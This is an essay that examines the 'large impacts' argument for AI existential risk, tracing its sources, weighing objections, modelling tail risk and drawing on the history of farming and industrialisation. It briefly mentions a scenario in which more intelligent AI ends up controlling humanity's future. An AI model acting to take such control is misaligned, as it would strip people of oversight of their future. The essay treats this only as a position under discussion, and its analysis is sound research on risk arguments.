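# Does transformative impact imply catastrophe? Objections to the "large impacts" argument for AI risk

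## What is the large impacts argument?

The large impacts argument is one of several arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction or to something comparably bad. It starts from how much AI will change the world, and it doesn't depend on any particular story about how AI goes wrong. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, put it ninth of the ten. Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote the list for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and they boiled the argument down to two premises. In plain words:

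1. AI will have very large effects, measured against the size of human society.
2. Large effects generally raise the chance of large risks.

The argument consists of only these two lines and doesn't state its conclusion, so the reader has to infer it from the title of the list.

Most of the other arguments on the list describe a route to disaster, such as people building capable systems whose goals turn out to be bad for humans, or AI making it quicker and easier to develop dangerous technologies. The large impacts argument doesn't describe one. *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, an earlier overview by AI Impacts, lists it under evidence that points to no specific scenario and covers it in a single line, which calls large impacts "heuristically indicative of risk". Grace and Young illustrate this rule of thumb with a photograph of replicas of Columbus's ships, and suggest in the caption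 that events with large consequences for many parts of life are arguably more likely to have catastrophic ones.

The phrase "generally raise the chance" in the second premise gives no probability. A development that takes the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million has raised it, but the disaster is still unlikely. On an ordinary reading, "large risks" also include a deep depression or a regional war, not only the end of humanity. Someone could therefore accept both premises and still think that AI will almost certainly not destroy us. One reader of the AI Impacts blog complained that the list fails to separate the claim that existential risk is possible from the claim that it is likely. An AI researcher who answered all ten arguments in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* granted both premises of this one ("As an AI optimist, I certainly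 hope so" and "Generally, sure") but was not convinced that any threat is imminent.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future or of that future's value. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This is a very high bar. Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover from either. The wiki version of AI Impacts' 2024 *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* emphasizes control instead, referring to extinction or drastic limits on human influence over the long-run future.

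*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced this sense of the term while explaining the priorities of the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered it as a rough, conceptual definition. It has stayed rough, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares the definitions in use and finds them ambiguous. The most important feature of the definition for the large impacts argument is that it covers only the size of the change, so it includes both a transformation that made everyone healthy and rich and one that killed everyone.

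### From "AI is a big deal" to "AI is a risk"

The earliest version of the argument that AI Impacts cites comes from a critic, Ben Garfinkel. He was speaking at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and he wanted them to examine why the movement had become so interested in AI. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) reconstructed what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument from three premises: (1) the effects that matter most are those that carry forward to future generations; (2) technology will probably make the distant future very different from the present; and (3) AI stands out among the technologies likely to make especially large changes. The conclusion is that working on AI is a really good way to get *leverage* over the future, meaning the ability to change a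 long-run outcome in a foreseeable direction. Garfinkel found all three premises plausible but denied that the conclusion follows from them.

A few months later, Richard Ngo returned from a conference on beneficial AI, struck by how varied the attendees' reasons for caring about AI safety were. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) sorted those reasons into six arguments, ordered roughly from most specific to most general. The last was the "argument from large impacts", which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Ngo argued that even if we are very uncertain about how AGI will arrive, it seems likely to have a very large impact, so research into how to direct that impact could be very valuable.

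Ngo gave the argument a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, AGI will change the economy at least as much as industrialisation did, so it will alter the course of the long-term future. In the strong form, AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Intelligence gave humans their control over the world, so we should expect much more intelligent entities to end up controlling our future unless there are reliable ways to prevent it.

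The labels are a bit misleading, because the strong form isn't just the weak form with bigger numbers. The weak form is about the size of a change. The strong form is about who ends up in charge, and it comes with a mechanism. AI Impacts evidently saw it this way too. When the group wrote up the argument on its own page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), it took the name from Ngo, moved the strong form out into a separate "second species argument", and set out what remained in five steps:

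1. The creation of advanced AI will probably have a large impact on the world of its time, compared with other developments.
2. So it is more likely than other developments to affect humanity's long-term trajectory.
3. Other things equal, a development with a larger impact on the future is more likely to be worth influencing.
4. Other things might not be equal, because some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI currently looks possible to influence.
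5. So advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

None of these steps involves harm. All five could be true, and AI would still be worth influencing, even if everyone knew that AI would be good for humanity and the only open question was whether it would be fairly good or wonderful. Yet the page opens by presenting the argument as support for the claim that advanced AI poses an existential risk. The argument needs another step to get from the fifth step to that claim. AI Impacts marks the page as incomplete, so perhaps somebody meant to add that step later.

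The name "large impacts argument" refers to two arguments. The conclusion of the *importance version* is only that AI is especially worth trying to influence. Garfinkel reconstructed this version, Ngo described it, and AI Impacts wrote it up in five steps. The conclusion of the *risk version*, which is the one on the 2024 list, is that AI is dangerous.

The list links to the five-step page for the full argument, but that page argues for a different claim and does not explain why large impacts should raise the chance of catastrophe. Young last edited the wiki copy on 13 August 2024, the day the list came out, and the steps are still the ones AI Impacts posted in September 2021.

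The list that made the risk version prominent names only one supporter, Ngo, and he does not clearly defend it. Grace and Young cite his 2019 post as a favourable discussion, and in a footnote Young gives an 80% chance that the people named in the list endorsed the respective argument at the time. But Ngo wrote that he did not necessarily endorse any of the six arguments he discussed, and his conclusion from large impacts was about the value of further research. The strong form in his post does sound alarming, but AI Impacts counts it as a separate argument.

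### The Englishman in 1780

Garfinkel's objection to the importance version is that a technology can be enormously important even if nobody can steer it. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel are among the most transformative technologies there have been, but it is very hard to imagine what an individual could have done early in the development of any of them to have a lasting and foreseeably positive effect.

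Garfinkel then imagines an Englishman in 1780 who is trying to make "this industry thing" go well. The man realizes, before nearly everyone else, that industry will change the world. Garfinkel still doubts that he could have done much to improve today's world in a way he could foresee. He might have made life better in a local mill, but he couldn't have known how that would affect people more than two centuries later.

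On this view, someone who cares about the long term needs to find something that could still turn out well or badly, and whose outcome will then last far into the future. Importance is perhaps necessary for this, but certainly not sufficient.

This leaves open whether AI offers leverage for some more specific reason, and Garfinkel considers several. AI might destabilise relations between great powers and lead to war, though even a mid-sized war might have little effect on the very long run. Decisions about AI might become locked in, as the design of the US Constitution was, but very few human decisions have lasted for centuries, and it is hard to know now what one would want to fix in place for a radically different world. Powerful systems might also cause accidents bad enough to derail civilisation, but in 2018 the case for this rested on a small body of writing with many toy examples. Garfinkel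 still thought AI safety and governance looked better than most things one could work on, partly because fewer than a hundred people were working on them with the very long term in mind. He objected to reaching that conclusion simply from the claim that AI is a big deal.

Ngo replies in one parenthetical sentence, which he labels a guess. He suggests that AI development will happen faster than the industrial revolution did, so power will be more concentrated during the transition and the long-term effects should be easier to influence. This is reasonable up to a point. Nobody was in charge of industrialisation, which spread through many workshops over several generations. If a handful of companies and governments run the AI transition within a few years, there are at least some identifiable people to persuade.

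But this reply deals with only half of the problem, because the Englishman lacked foresight as well as power. Giving fewer people control over decisions doesn't help them know which choice will look good in two hundred years, and a faster transition leaves less time to find out. The reply also depends on the transition being fast. In a later survey of the historical record, *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) concluded that general purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually and in a staggered way, because many frictions slow their adoption. AI could be an exception, but Ngo doesn't argue in that sentence that it will be.

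This dispute doesn't affect the risk version, because leverage is about whether anyone can change the outcome, while risk is about how likely a terrible outcome is. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and nobody could deflect it, we would have no leverage, but the danger would be extreme. People might also have plenty of leverage over a technology whose worst plausible result is a mild disappointment. So the risk version is no weaker if Garfinkel is right about 1780, and no stronger if Ngo is right about concentrated power, unless someone also argues that concentrated power is itself dangerous, which would be a new argument with its own mechanism.

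### What the public made of it

Grace and Young also tested their arguments on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers four small polls from 2024 with about 570 participants in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants gave a probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Then they read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

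In the main poll, 65% of people didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Grace and Young considered the large impacts argument one of the worst. It was also among the least effective at raising people's probabilities, along with the arguments about black boxes and competition between many agents. Only the argument from expert opinion clearly did worse.

This evidence is too weak to rely on. The dummy argument about music ranked third from the bottom for raising probabilities but third from the top for being compelling, which suggests that the ratings depended on much besides the quality of the arguments. Presentation also mattered. In the first round, where counterarguments appeared under each argument, three times as many people lowered their probability as raised it. Grace calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy". Still, the people who listed the large impacts argument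 thought it was weak, and the public's responses gave them no reason to change their minds.

### Will the effects be that large?

The first premise looks solid. Garfinkel argues that if AI replaces human labour in most domains, the closest historical precedents will be the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. In the December 2025 issue of its magazine, the International Monetary Fund ranked AI as a possible rival to steam, electricity and computing, but warned that the full economic impact will take time (IMF 2025). This warning is about how quickly the impact will arrive, while the argument requires only that it be large. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Grace and Young state in one sentence and do not defend.

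## Does a larger impact mean a larger chance of catastrophe?

Taken literally, the claim that a larger impact means a larger chance of catastrophe is false. People change the future enormously all the time without making disaster any likelier. Grace and Young give two examples, electricity and butterflies, in their own objections to the argument. Both objections have good replies, but each reply changes the second premise.

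### Electricity and butterflies

According to the electricity objection, the claim that AI will have very large impacts is vague. AI is a large bundle of technologies, so it would be surprising if it didn't have large effects overall, and the same is true of many other bundles. Grace and Young give the example of worldwide electricity production. Whether it continues or stops makes a gigantic difference to the world, but nobody concludes that power companies are an existential risk.

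The natural reply is that power companies have this impact by keeping things as they are, and that stopping would be the large departure from the present. So the premise should be about large departures from the present, not the difference between any two worlds someone chooses to compare. With that amendment, the example supports the argument a little, since a permanent global blackout would probably kill a great many people.

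The butterfly objection is that minor changes often have large effects, as when a butterfly flapping its wings leads to a hurricane months later. Grace and Young suggest that, by this reasoning, perhaps we should avoid even everyday actions like leaving the house.

The same worry applies to everyday decisions. In *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and they in turn slightly delay others, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does follows from the decision to stop. The good and bad effects will not cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down and the typical distance from the start grows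 with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the walker is on average about 80 steps from the start.

So helping the old lady has a huge impact, but it doesn't change the probability of disaster. For every story in which helping her leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. We should give the two stories the same probability, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping. Staying at home is no safer than going out, because it has just as many untraceable effects.

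This reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which two possibilities are equally probable if the evidence doesn't favour either. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle, and in its unrestricted form it does lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of a half, or divide them into ten colours and give red a tenth. Greaves concedes this but argues that restricted forms of the principle must be right, since medical statistics and ordinary reasoning about coins depend on them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between harmless and troubling cases fails. Still, it is hard to see what could justify thinking that the dictator is more likely if you help.

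MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, found a limit to this response. In their example, rolling a pair of magic dice will either save a stranger's life or kill one, with roughly even odds, and you get a dollar for rolling. Anyone who thinks that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them should refuse to roll. But a drive to the supermarket is a similar gamble, because over the centuries it will cause some deaths and prevent others, so they should refuse to drive too. MacAskill and Mogensen present this as a problem for moral views that treat harm and benefit differently. It doesn't support the large impacts argument, which is about how likely a catastrophe is, because the drive doesn't change that likelihood.

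AI is more like what Greaves calls complex cluelessness than like the case of the old lady. In complex cluelessness, we have real reasons to expect an action's long-run effects to be good, real reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children, which affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. The same is true of the arguments about AI. We can't dismiss AI risk the way we dismiss the butterfly, but we have to weigh the particular reasons for expecting good or harm, because we can't infer which is more likely from the size of the impact.

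### Six more objections

The fuller AI Impacts page has six further objections, written against the importance version. Half of them also damage the risk version.

One objection is that the argument is only a heuristic, which "isn't strictly true, and it isn't clear how true it is". The example of the old lady shows that it isn't strictly true. A heuristic can still be useful, but someone has to check how often it works, and the obvious place to check is the historical record.

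Another problem is that nobody has said what counts as a "development". AI Impacts asks whether modern science is one, or global agriculture surviving for another year, and why we should count advanced AI as a single development when we could count each algorithmic tweak separately. The more we lump together, the bigger the development. This is a serious problem for the risk version of the argument, because the same AI progress looks worrying if we count it as one development with a huge impact, but not if we count it as ten thousand tweaks with small impacts. How we count can't change the real danger. That depends on whether the parts can go wrong together, which we can't tell from their combined size.

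AI Impacts also asks what we are comparing AI with. The baseline could be a world that never has any AI or one that stays like the present forever, but neither is at all likely. The risk version of the argument has to compare the chance of catastrophe with AI to the chance without it. A world without AI still has nuclear weapons and pandemics, so if AI made those much less dangerous, it could have an enormous impact and lower the total risk.

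The other three objections, like the dispute about leverage, are about how to spend one's time, not how dangerous AI is. Thinking about scale can help you decide not to spend half an hour choosing a flavour of jam, but it is much less useful for comparing work on AI with work on functional institutions, since both are vaguely big and your own contribution to either is probably tiny. AI Impacts would rather estimate how easy a development is to influence than treat this as a possible exception, because it matters as much as the stakes. "Influencing developments" may also be a poor description of valuable work, because it leaves out actions that don't respond to what others are doing.

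### Average and spread

A toy example with invented numbers helps show when a larger impact is dangerous. Suppose a single number measures how much a technology changes human welfare, with zero meaning no change and anything below −10 meaning catastrophe. Nobody knows the number in advance, so we describe it with a probability distribution, which has a mean (the average outcome) and a spread (the standard deviation, or roughly how far outcomes typically fall from the average). The table gives the chance of catastrophe for three technologies, first with a normal distribution (the bell curve) and then with a distribution that makes extreme outcomes more common.

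| Technology | Mean | Spread | Chance of catastrophe, bell curve | Chance of catastrophe, fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1 | 3 | about 0.01% | about 0.4% |
| Everything tripled | 3 | 9 | about 7% | about 4% |
| Large and reliably good | 15 | 5 | less than one in a million | about 0.2% |

On the bell curve, tripling both the mean and the spread makes catastrophe about 600 times as likely, even though the average outcome improves. So the second premise has some merit. If a bigger technology has the same possible effects as a smaller one, but multiplied, then outcomes that were merely bad become catastrophic.

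But the third technology has by far the largest average effect, and on the bell curve it is the safest. A large impact is dangerous only if it brings a wide spread of outcomes or a low average. Even multiplying every outcome can raise the chance of catastrophe only so far, because it never turns a good outcome into a bad one. The modest technology has a 37% chance of making things worse, so scaling it up can't raise the chance of catastrophe above 37%. For the large and reliably good technology, the limit is about 0.1% on the bell curve.

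Using a bell curve means making the strong assumption that extreme outcomes become rare extremely quickly as you move away from the average. Statisticians call this having thin tails. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, illustrate the difference with weight and wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, because weight has thin tails, but wealth has fat tails, so one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people put together.

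The last column of the table uses a standard fat-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) with the same means and spreads. Under this curve, the reliably good technology's chance of catastrophe rises from about one in 3.5 million to about one in 600. So to conclude that a transformation is safe because its expected benefits are large, one also needs to know something about the tails, and it is very hard to know much about them for a technology without close precedents.

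### The fall and the pebbles

Taleb and colleagues, writing about genetically modified (GM) crops, also argue that size itself is a reason for fear. They defend a version of the precautionary principle, under which nobody should take an action suspected of threatening severe global harm unless it is almost certainly safe. They apply the principle only to risks of *ruin*, meaning irreversible harm to the whole system, such as human extinction.

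Their argument about size is that harm grows faster than its cause. A fall from ten metres injures you more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre, and a big stone hurts more than the same weight of pebbles thrown one at a time. In general, if *h*(*X*) is the harm from a shock of size *X*, then one large shock does more harm than *k* shocks that are each *k* times smaller:

*h*(*X*) > *k* × *h*(*X*/*k*)

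They think this must hold for anything fragile that still exists. There are millions of recorded earthquakes every year, and if each one damaged a coffee cup on a table in proportion to its strength, the cup would soon fall apart. It survives because small tremors only make it wobble, although one large earthquake would smash it. They answer the butterfly objection the same way. The Earth has survived trillions of small disturbances, so scratching your nose does not threaten life on the planet.

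This seems right about shocks such as falls and stones, but those are harmful at any size large enough to have an effect. Taleb and colleagues show that a bigger version of a harmful change is likely to be disproportionately worse. The second premise requires that big changes tend to be harmful, which they don't show.

They worry more about whether harm can spread than about its size. They think society can handle small amounts of nuclear power with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the harm from an accident stays local. But they want severe limits on GM crops, which they believe can spread uncontrollably and put the whole system at risk even in small amounts. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who is generally sceptical of arguments about the burden of proof, agrees that risks which hit everyone together, like asteroids and world wars, are different from risks like car crashes.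 AI looks more worrying by this standard than by size alone, because copies of one system can run in many places and share the same faults.

The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), accepts that one fall from 100 feet is far worse than 100 falls from one foot, but argues that Taleb and colleagues have mistaken the small falls for the large one. In Novella's view, each new GM crop is like a fall from one foot, and the harms don't accumulate because ecosystems have many ways of restoring their balance. Even invasive species, which Novella considers much riskier than GM crops, cause terrible local damage without making the whole system collapse.

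The philosopher Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, objects that "GMO" isn't a single thing with a single level of risk. Breeders have produced potatoes without a certain starch both by splicing DNA and by inducing mutations, and it would be odd to fear only the spliced ones. The same bundling problem arises with AI, because many small changes, with time to recover between them, might transform the world as thoroughly as one sudden change and be much safer.

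Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so that any real chance of it outweighs every possible benefit, which would make most of this discussion irrelevant. Novella would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth in return for cheap, clean fusion power, and most people would probably agree after thinking about how small that chance is. More seriously, refusing a technology can also carry a tiny chance of ruin. The expected harm is then infinite whether we accept the technology or refuse it, so comparing the two can't show which is better.

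### A premise that works better

The second premise is much more plausible if we restate it as *large, fast and poorly understood departures from a tolerable state raise the chance of disaster*. Limiting it to departures removes the power companies as a counterexample. A fast change leaves less time to notice mistakes and recover from them, and a poorly understood one has a wider range of possible outcomes. The starting state has to be tolerable because otherwise there would be little to lose.

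That last condition is easy to take for granted. In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2019), the blogger Alan Forrester relays the physicist David Deutsch's objection that precaution assumes our current knowledge is basically fine, when it may contain errors that could destroy civilisation, and that the only remedy is to get better at solving problems. Deutsch is right that standing still isn't automatically safe, and if the present is dangerous enough, a large departure from it could lower the total risk. But the world can be tolerable even if it isn't safe, because billions of people have lives worth protecting, and a change that nobody understands could easily make their situation worse.

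The repair makes the argument largely dependent on other arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts already lists speed as a separate argument, on the grounds that events could move too fast for humans to make meaningful choices. It also lists "powerful black boxes", the argument that developers don't understand the mechanisms inside the systems they train. Both face objections. AI might speed up human participation too, and people have long used and improved biological products without deeply understanding them. In its earlier overview, AI Impacts calls the argument from speed only "heuristically suggestive" and adds that the burden of proof should arguably be high for something as implausible as the destruction of humanity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that applies the precautionary principle to AI, also relies on scientists' disagreement about whether the existential threat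 is real, rather than on the size of AI's impact.

Even the repaired premise is far weaker than "transformative, therefore catastrophic", because it doesn't specify a probability. In the toy example, widening the reliably good technology's spread of outcomes from 5 to 6 makes catastrophe more than fifty times as likely under the bell curve, but the chance is still only about one in 65,000. And since "transformative" refers only to size, someone still has to show that the change will be fast and poorly understood, and that its expected benefits are too small to keep the chance of catastrophe tiny anyway.

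## Did agriculture and industrialization make life better, and for whom?

Humanity has already lived through two changes as large as the one AI might bring. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, and in the eighteenth century Britain began to replace muscle with coal and machines. Humanity survived both changes, growing from probably a few million people before farming to about a billion in 1800 and more than eight billion today. By the usual estimates, worldwide life expectancy has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to more than 70, while the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from roughly three-quarters to roughly a tenth. If the two largest transformations on record left people more numerous, longer-lived and richer, it's hard to see why the size of a change should be a sign of disaster.

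The best-known objection to the large impacts argument is that agriculture and industrialisation didn't cause human extinction and made life better. The first claim is certain, but the second is disputed because the people who enjoy the benefits today are mostly not the people who lived through the changes.

### Recent appeals to history

Several writers appealed to the historical record in 2026, but they made different claims. Schlott (2026) made the broadest one in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Schlott argued that history shows technology makes lives better, not worse. Huddleston (2026), also at Cato, argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that societies have found ways to balance the risks "without shutting down innovation". An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) conceded that AI will probably bring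 disparities in wealth and opportunity, because progress always has.

Other writers point to false alarms. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, argued that an overblown existential panic comes with every new technology, and Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, similarly argued that history is full of apocalyptic warnings. These claims are about how often people panic, and they would hold even if technology had made most people miserable. Kitson also cites newspapers in the 1940s that warned that the first electronic computers might go from "the controlled monster" to "the monster in control". People still disagree about whether computers will end up in control, so it is too early to call that warning a false alarm.

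### What farming did to farmers

Most of the evidence on early farmers' health comes from their height. Children who are often ill or hungry tend to grow up shorter, so a drop in adult height suggests that children were ill or hungry more often. Early farmers in western Europe were about 10 cm shorter on average than the hunter-gatherers before them. But many of those farmers descended from migrants, so part of the difference could be genetic.

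In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues tried to separate the effects of genes and childhood conditions on height. They studied 167 European skeletons, from about 38,000 to 2,400 years old, that had both DNA data and height estimates from the bones. They used the DNA to give each person a genetic score for height, then checked whether the person had grown as tall as the score predicted. After accounting for these scores, early farmers were on average 3.82 cm shorter than earlier foragers. If farming had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

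This evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The sample contains only 23 foragers, and the genetic score explains only about 8% of the variation in height, so it misses most of the genetic influence. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for broad ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and the 4% became 12%. The recovery after the Neolithic period (the age of the first farmers) almost vanished. Before this adjustment, early farmers were 2.21 cm shorter than later people, relative to their genetic scores; after it, the difference was 0.38 cm. So part of Europeans' later gain in height may have come from taller people moving in rather than from better childhoods.

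A larger study supports the same conclusion. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. The first farmers were shorter and lighter than the foragers before them, and body size recovered gradually over about 6,000 years. But all 52 foragers came from two cemeteries on the Danube in Serbia, where people lived in fairly settled villages and had plenty of fish. They may have been unusually well fed, in which case the comparison makes farming look worse than it was.

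According to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, people in many regions were already getting smaller before they took up farming, so farming can't have started the decline there. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found the same pattern in the central Mediterranean, though the decline there became sharper from about 9,000 years ago and reached its low point about 6,500 years ago.

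Height is also a poor measure of some of the things that matter most, such as violence. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that overall violence fell as societies grew, which would count in farming's favour. The essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* objects that Pinker's case relies on studies of present-day hunter-gatherers, who already face fierce competition for resources, partly because of farming. Early farming probably made childhood harder in much of Europe, but nobody knows by how much, or whether it made life as a whole worse.

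### More births and more deaths

Farming clearly increased the population. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) compared the share of young skeletons in cemeteries, a sign of high birth rates, with the number of radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, which rises with population. Both measures show faster population growth after farming arrived. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports an estimate that fertility in the Levant rose from 4.5 to ten children per woman.

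*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory in which early farming populations grew by 1% to 2% a year, doubling every 35 to 70 years, until deaths caught up with births. In this theory, more infants died because of new diseases, contamination by faeces, poorer diets and shorter breastfeeding.

In a population that isn't growing, on average about two of each woman's children survive to become parents. If women have 4.5 children each, a little over half of those children never become parents, mostly because they die first. If women have ten, eight in ten never do. Fertility may well have fallen from its peak before growth stopped, but in a steady population, a higher birth rate always means more early deaths or more childless adults.

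Whether farming was good therefore depends heavily on whether we care about average or total welfare. Suppose, using invented welfare scores, that five million foragers each had a life worth 10, and farming replaced them with 500 million people whose lives were worth 6 each. Average welfare falls by 40%, but total welfare rises sixtyfold. People who think extra worthwhile lives make the world better could call this a triumph. Someone who cares about how well people live, not how many there are, would call it a disaster that lasted until living standards recovered.

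The answer also depends on the date at which we judge. By the usual demographic estimates, most people ever born lived after the invention of farming and before industrialisation. Life is better now, but the typical farmer in history lived before vaccines and factories and did not share in the improvement.

### Foragers and their replacements

Averages also don't show who died out. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared the DNA of six foragers and 67 farming-era people from Britain. Farming reached Britain about 4000 BC, and archaeologists had long disagreed about whether local foragers took it up or newcomers brought it. The DNA strongly suggests that newcomers brought it. On average, about 74% of the farming-era people's ancestry came from farmers who had originally spread from around the Aegean. Most of the rest was forager ancestry that the migrants had probably picked up on the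 continent. Brace and colleagues found clear signs of recent mixing with foragers only in western Scotland.

DNA evidence shows that the people of farming Britain were mostly not descended from its earlier foragers, though it doesn't show whether the newcomers killed the foragers, infected them or simply outnumbered them. If we say that farming eventually made "the British" better off, we treat one population's losses and another's gains as if they happened to the same group.

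The farmers later met a similar fate. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* (Armit and Reich, 2021) discusses a second massive turnover in Britain's genetic make-up more than a thousand years later, around the arrival of a new style of pottery and burial. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar history in Denmark.

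None of this was an existential catastrophe, because humanity survived and kept its long-term potential. But the foragers of Britain would have found it hard to tell what happened to them apart from such a catastrophe.

### Sixty years of slow wages

The record for industrialisation is better, and it is much better documented. The economic historian Robert Allen calls its bad period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared how much British workers produced with what their wages could buy:

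| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

A weaver who started work in 1780 would probably have died before wages started rising quickly. Real wages didn't grow between 1800 and 1830, when the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution were spreading. The profits went mainly to owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth.

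Allen thinks the lag in wages was part of how industrialisation worked. New technology made capital more valuable, and owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital for wages to catch up. Other historians blame bad luck and bad policy, including poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. The cause matters for drawing lessons about AI, because we can't learn what a new technology does to wages from bad harvests in the 1810s. The economic historian Gregory Clark goes further and argues that workers gained more than capitalists did, but Allen finds his wage and output figures unconvincing.

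Even on Allen's figures, there is a fair case that industrialization helped British workers. Britain's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and in earlier centuries that kind of growth tended to push wages down. Without the new machines, wages might have fallen instead of staying nearly flat.

Wages don't measure health, though. *If AI is normal technology* correctly points to high death rates in the crowded industrial towns, especially among children. It also says that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which is far too high. That figure is closer to the share of *workers* who made things of any kind, many of whom worked at home or in small workshops.

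Life expectancy rose later, partly because of sewers and vaccines. The essay treats public health as a separate kind of technology that helped people almost immediately, but a defender of industry could reply that industrial wealth paid for the sewers. The bundling problem arises again here. Industrialisation greatly lengthened people's lives if it includes sanitation, but otherwise it deserves less of the credit and is still to blame for the pollution.

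The losses also fell on particular people. *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, as mainly skilled workers who had served seven-year apprenticeships and were losing their trade to machines. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Most other people stood to gain cheaper cloth. The article predicts that opposition to AI will fail in much the same way, but warns that the gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones could be longer this time and "maybe unbridgeable".

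### Harms that came later

Industrialisation also brought dangers that nobody in 1840 could have taken into account. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* plots economic output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years, and both rise sharply with the industrial revolution. It treats both as measures of long-term human progress, although war-making capacity is an odd choice. It also uses nuclear weapons as an example of a practically irreversible change, because humanity can't forget how to make them.

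Nuclear weapons have so far done far less harm than they could have, but that doesn't show that the danger is small. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5% a year (an invented figure), there would be about a two-in-three chance of getting through eighty years without one, but also a 39% chance of one in the next hundred.

Climate change is similar in that people have enjoyed the products of coal and oil for two centuries, while much of the damage from burning them is still to come. Neither problem has to destroy humanity, and industry has also produced ways to deal with both, such as solar panels. But any judgment of industrialisation has to be provisional, because we don't yet know how bad these harms will be.

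Nuclear weapons weaken the historical objection more than slow wage growth does, because the risk version of the argument is about the chance of disaster. A long period of low pay isn't an existential catastrophe, however miserable it was. But industrialisation gave people the means to destroy cities in minutes, and that is a large risk even if nobody ever starts a nuclear war.

### Two opposite lessons

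*If AI is normal technology* accepts that both revolutions were good in the long run but argues that optimists overlook the transition. Its title alludes to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology" comparable to earlier revolutions. The essay replies that a normal revolution harms most of the people it immediately affects.

The essay estimates that agriculture's bad period lasted about ten thousand years and industry's about a hundred, and suggests that AI's could be shorter still. Even a short transition could include engineered pandemics or nuclear war. AI's benefits so far are little reassurance, because farming also gave people more food at first, and its worst effects came later. The essay gives two-to-one odds that, if transhumanists in 2040 agree that superintelligent AI has brought at least a moderately good future, people will also widely agree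 that AI was clearly harmful for some period on the way there.

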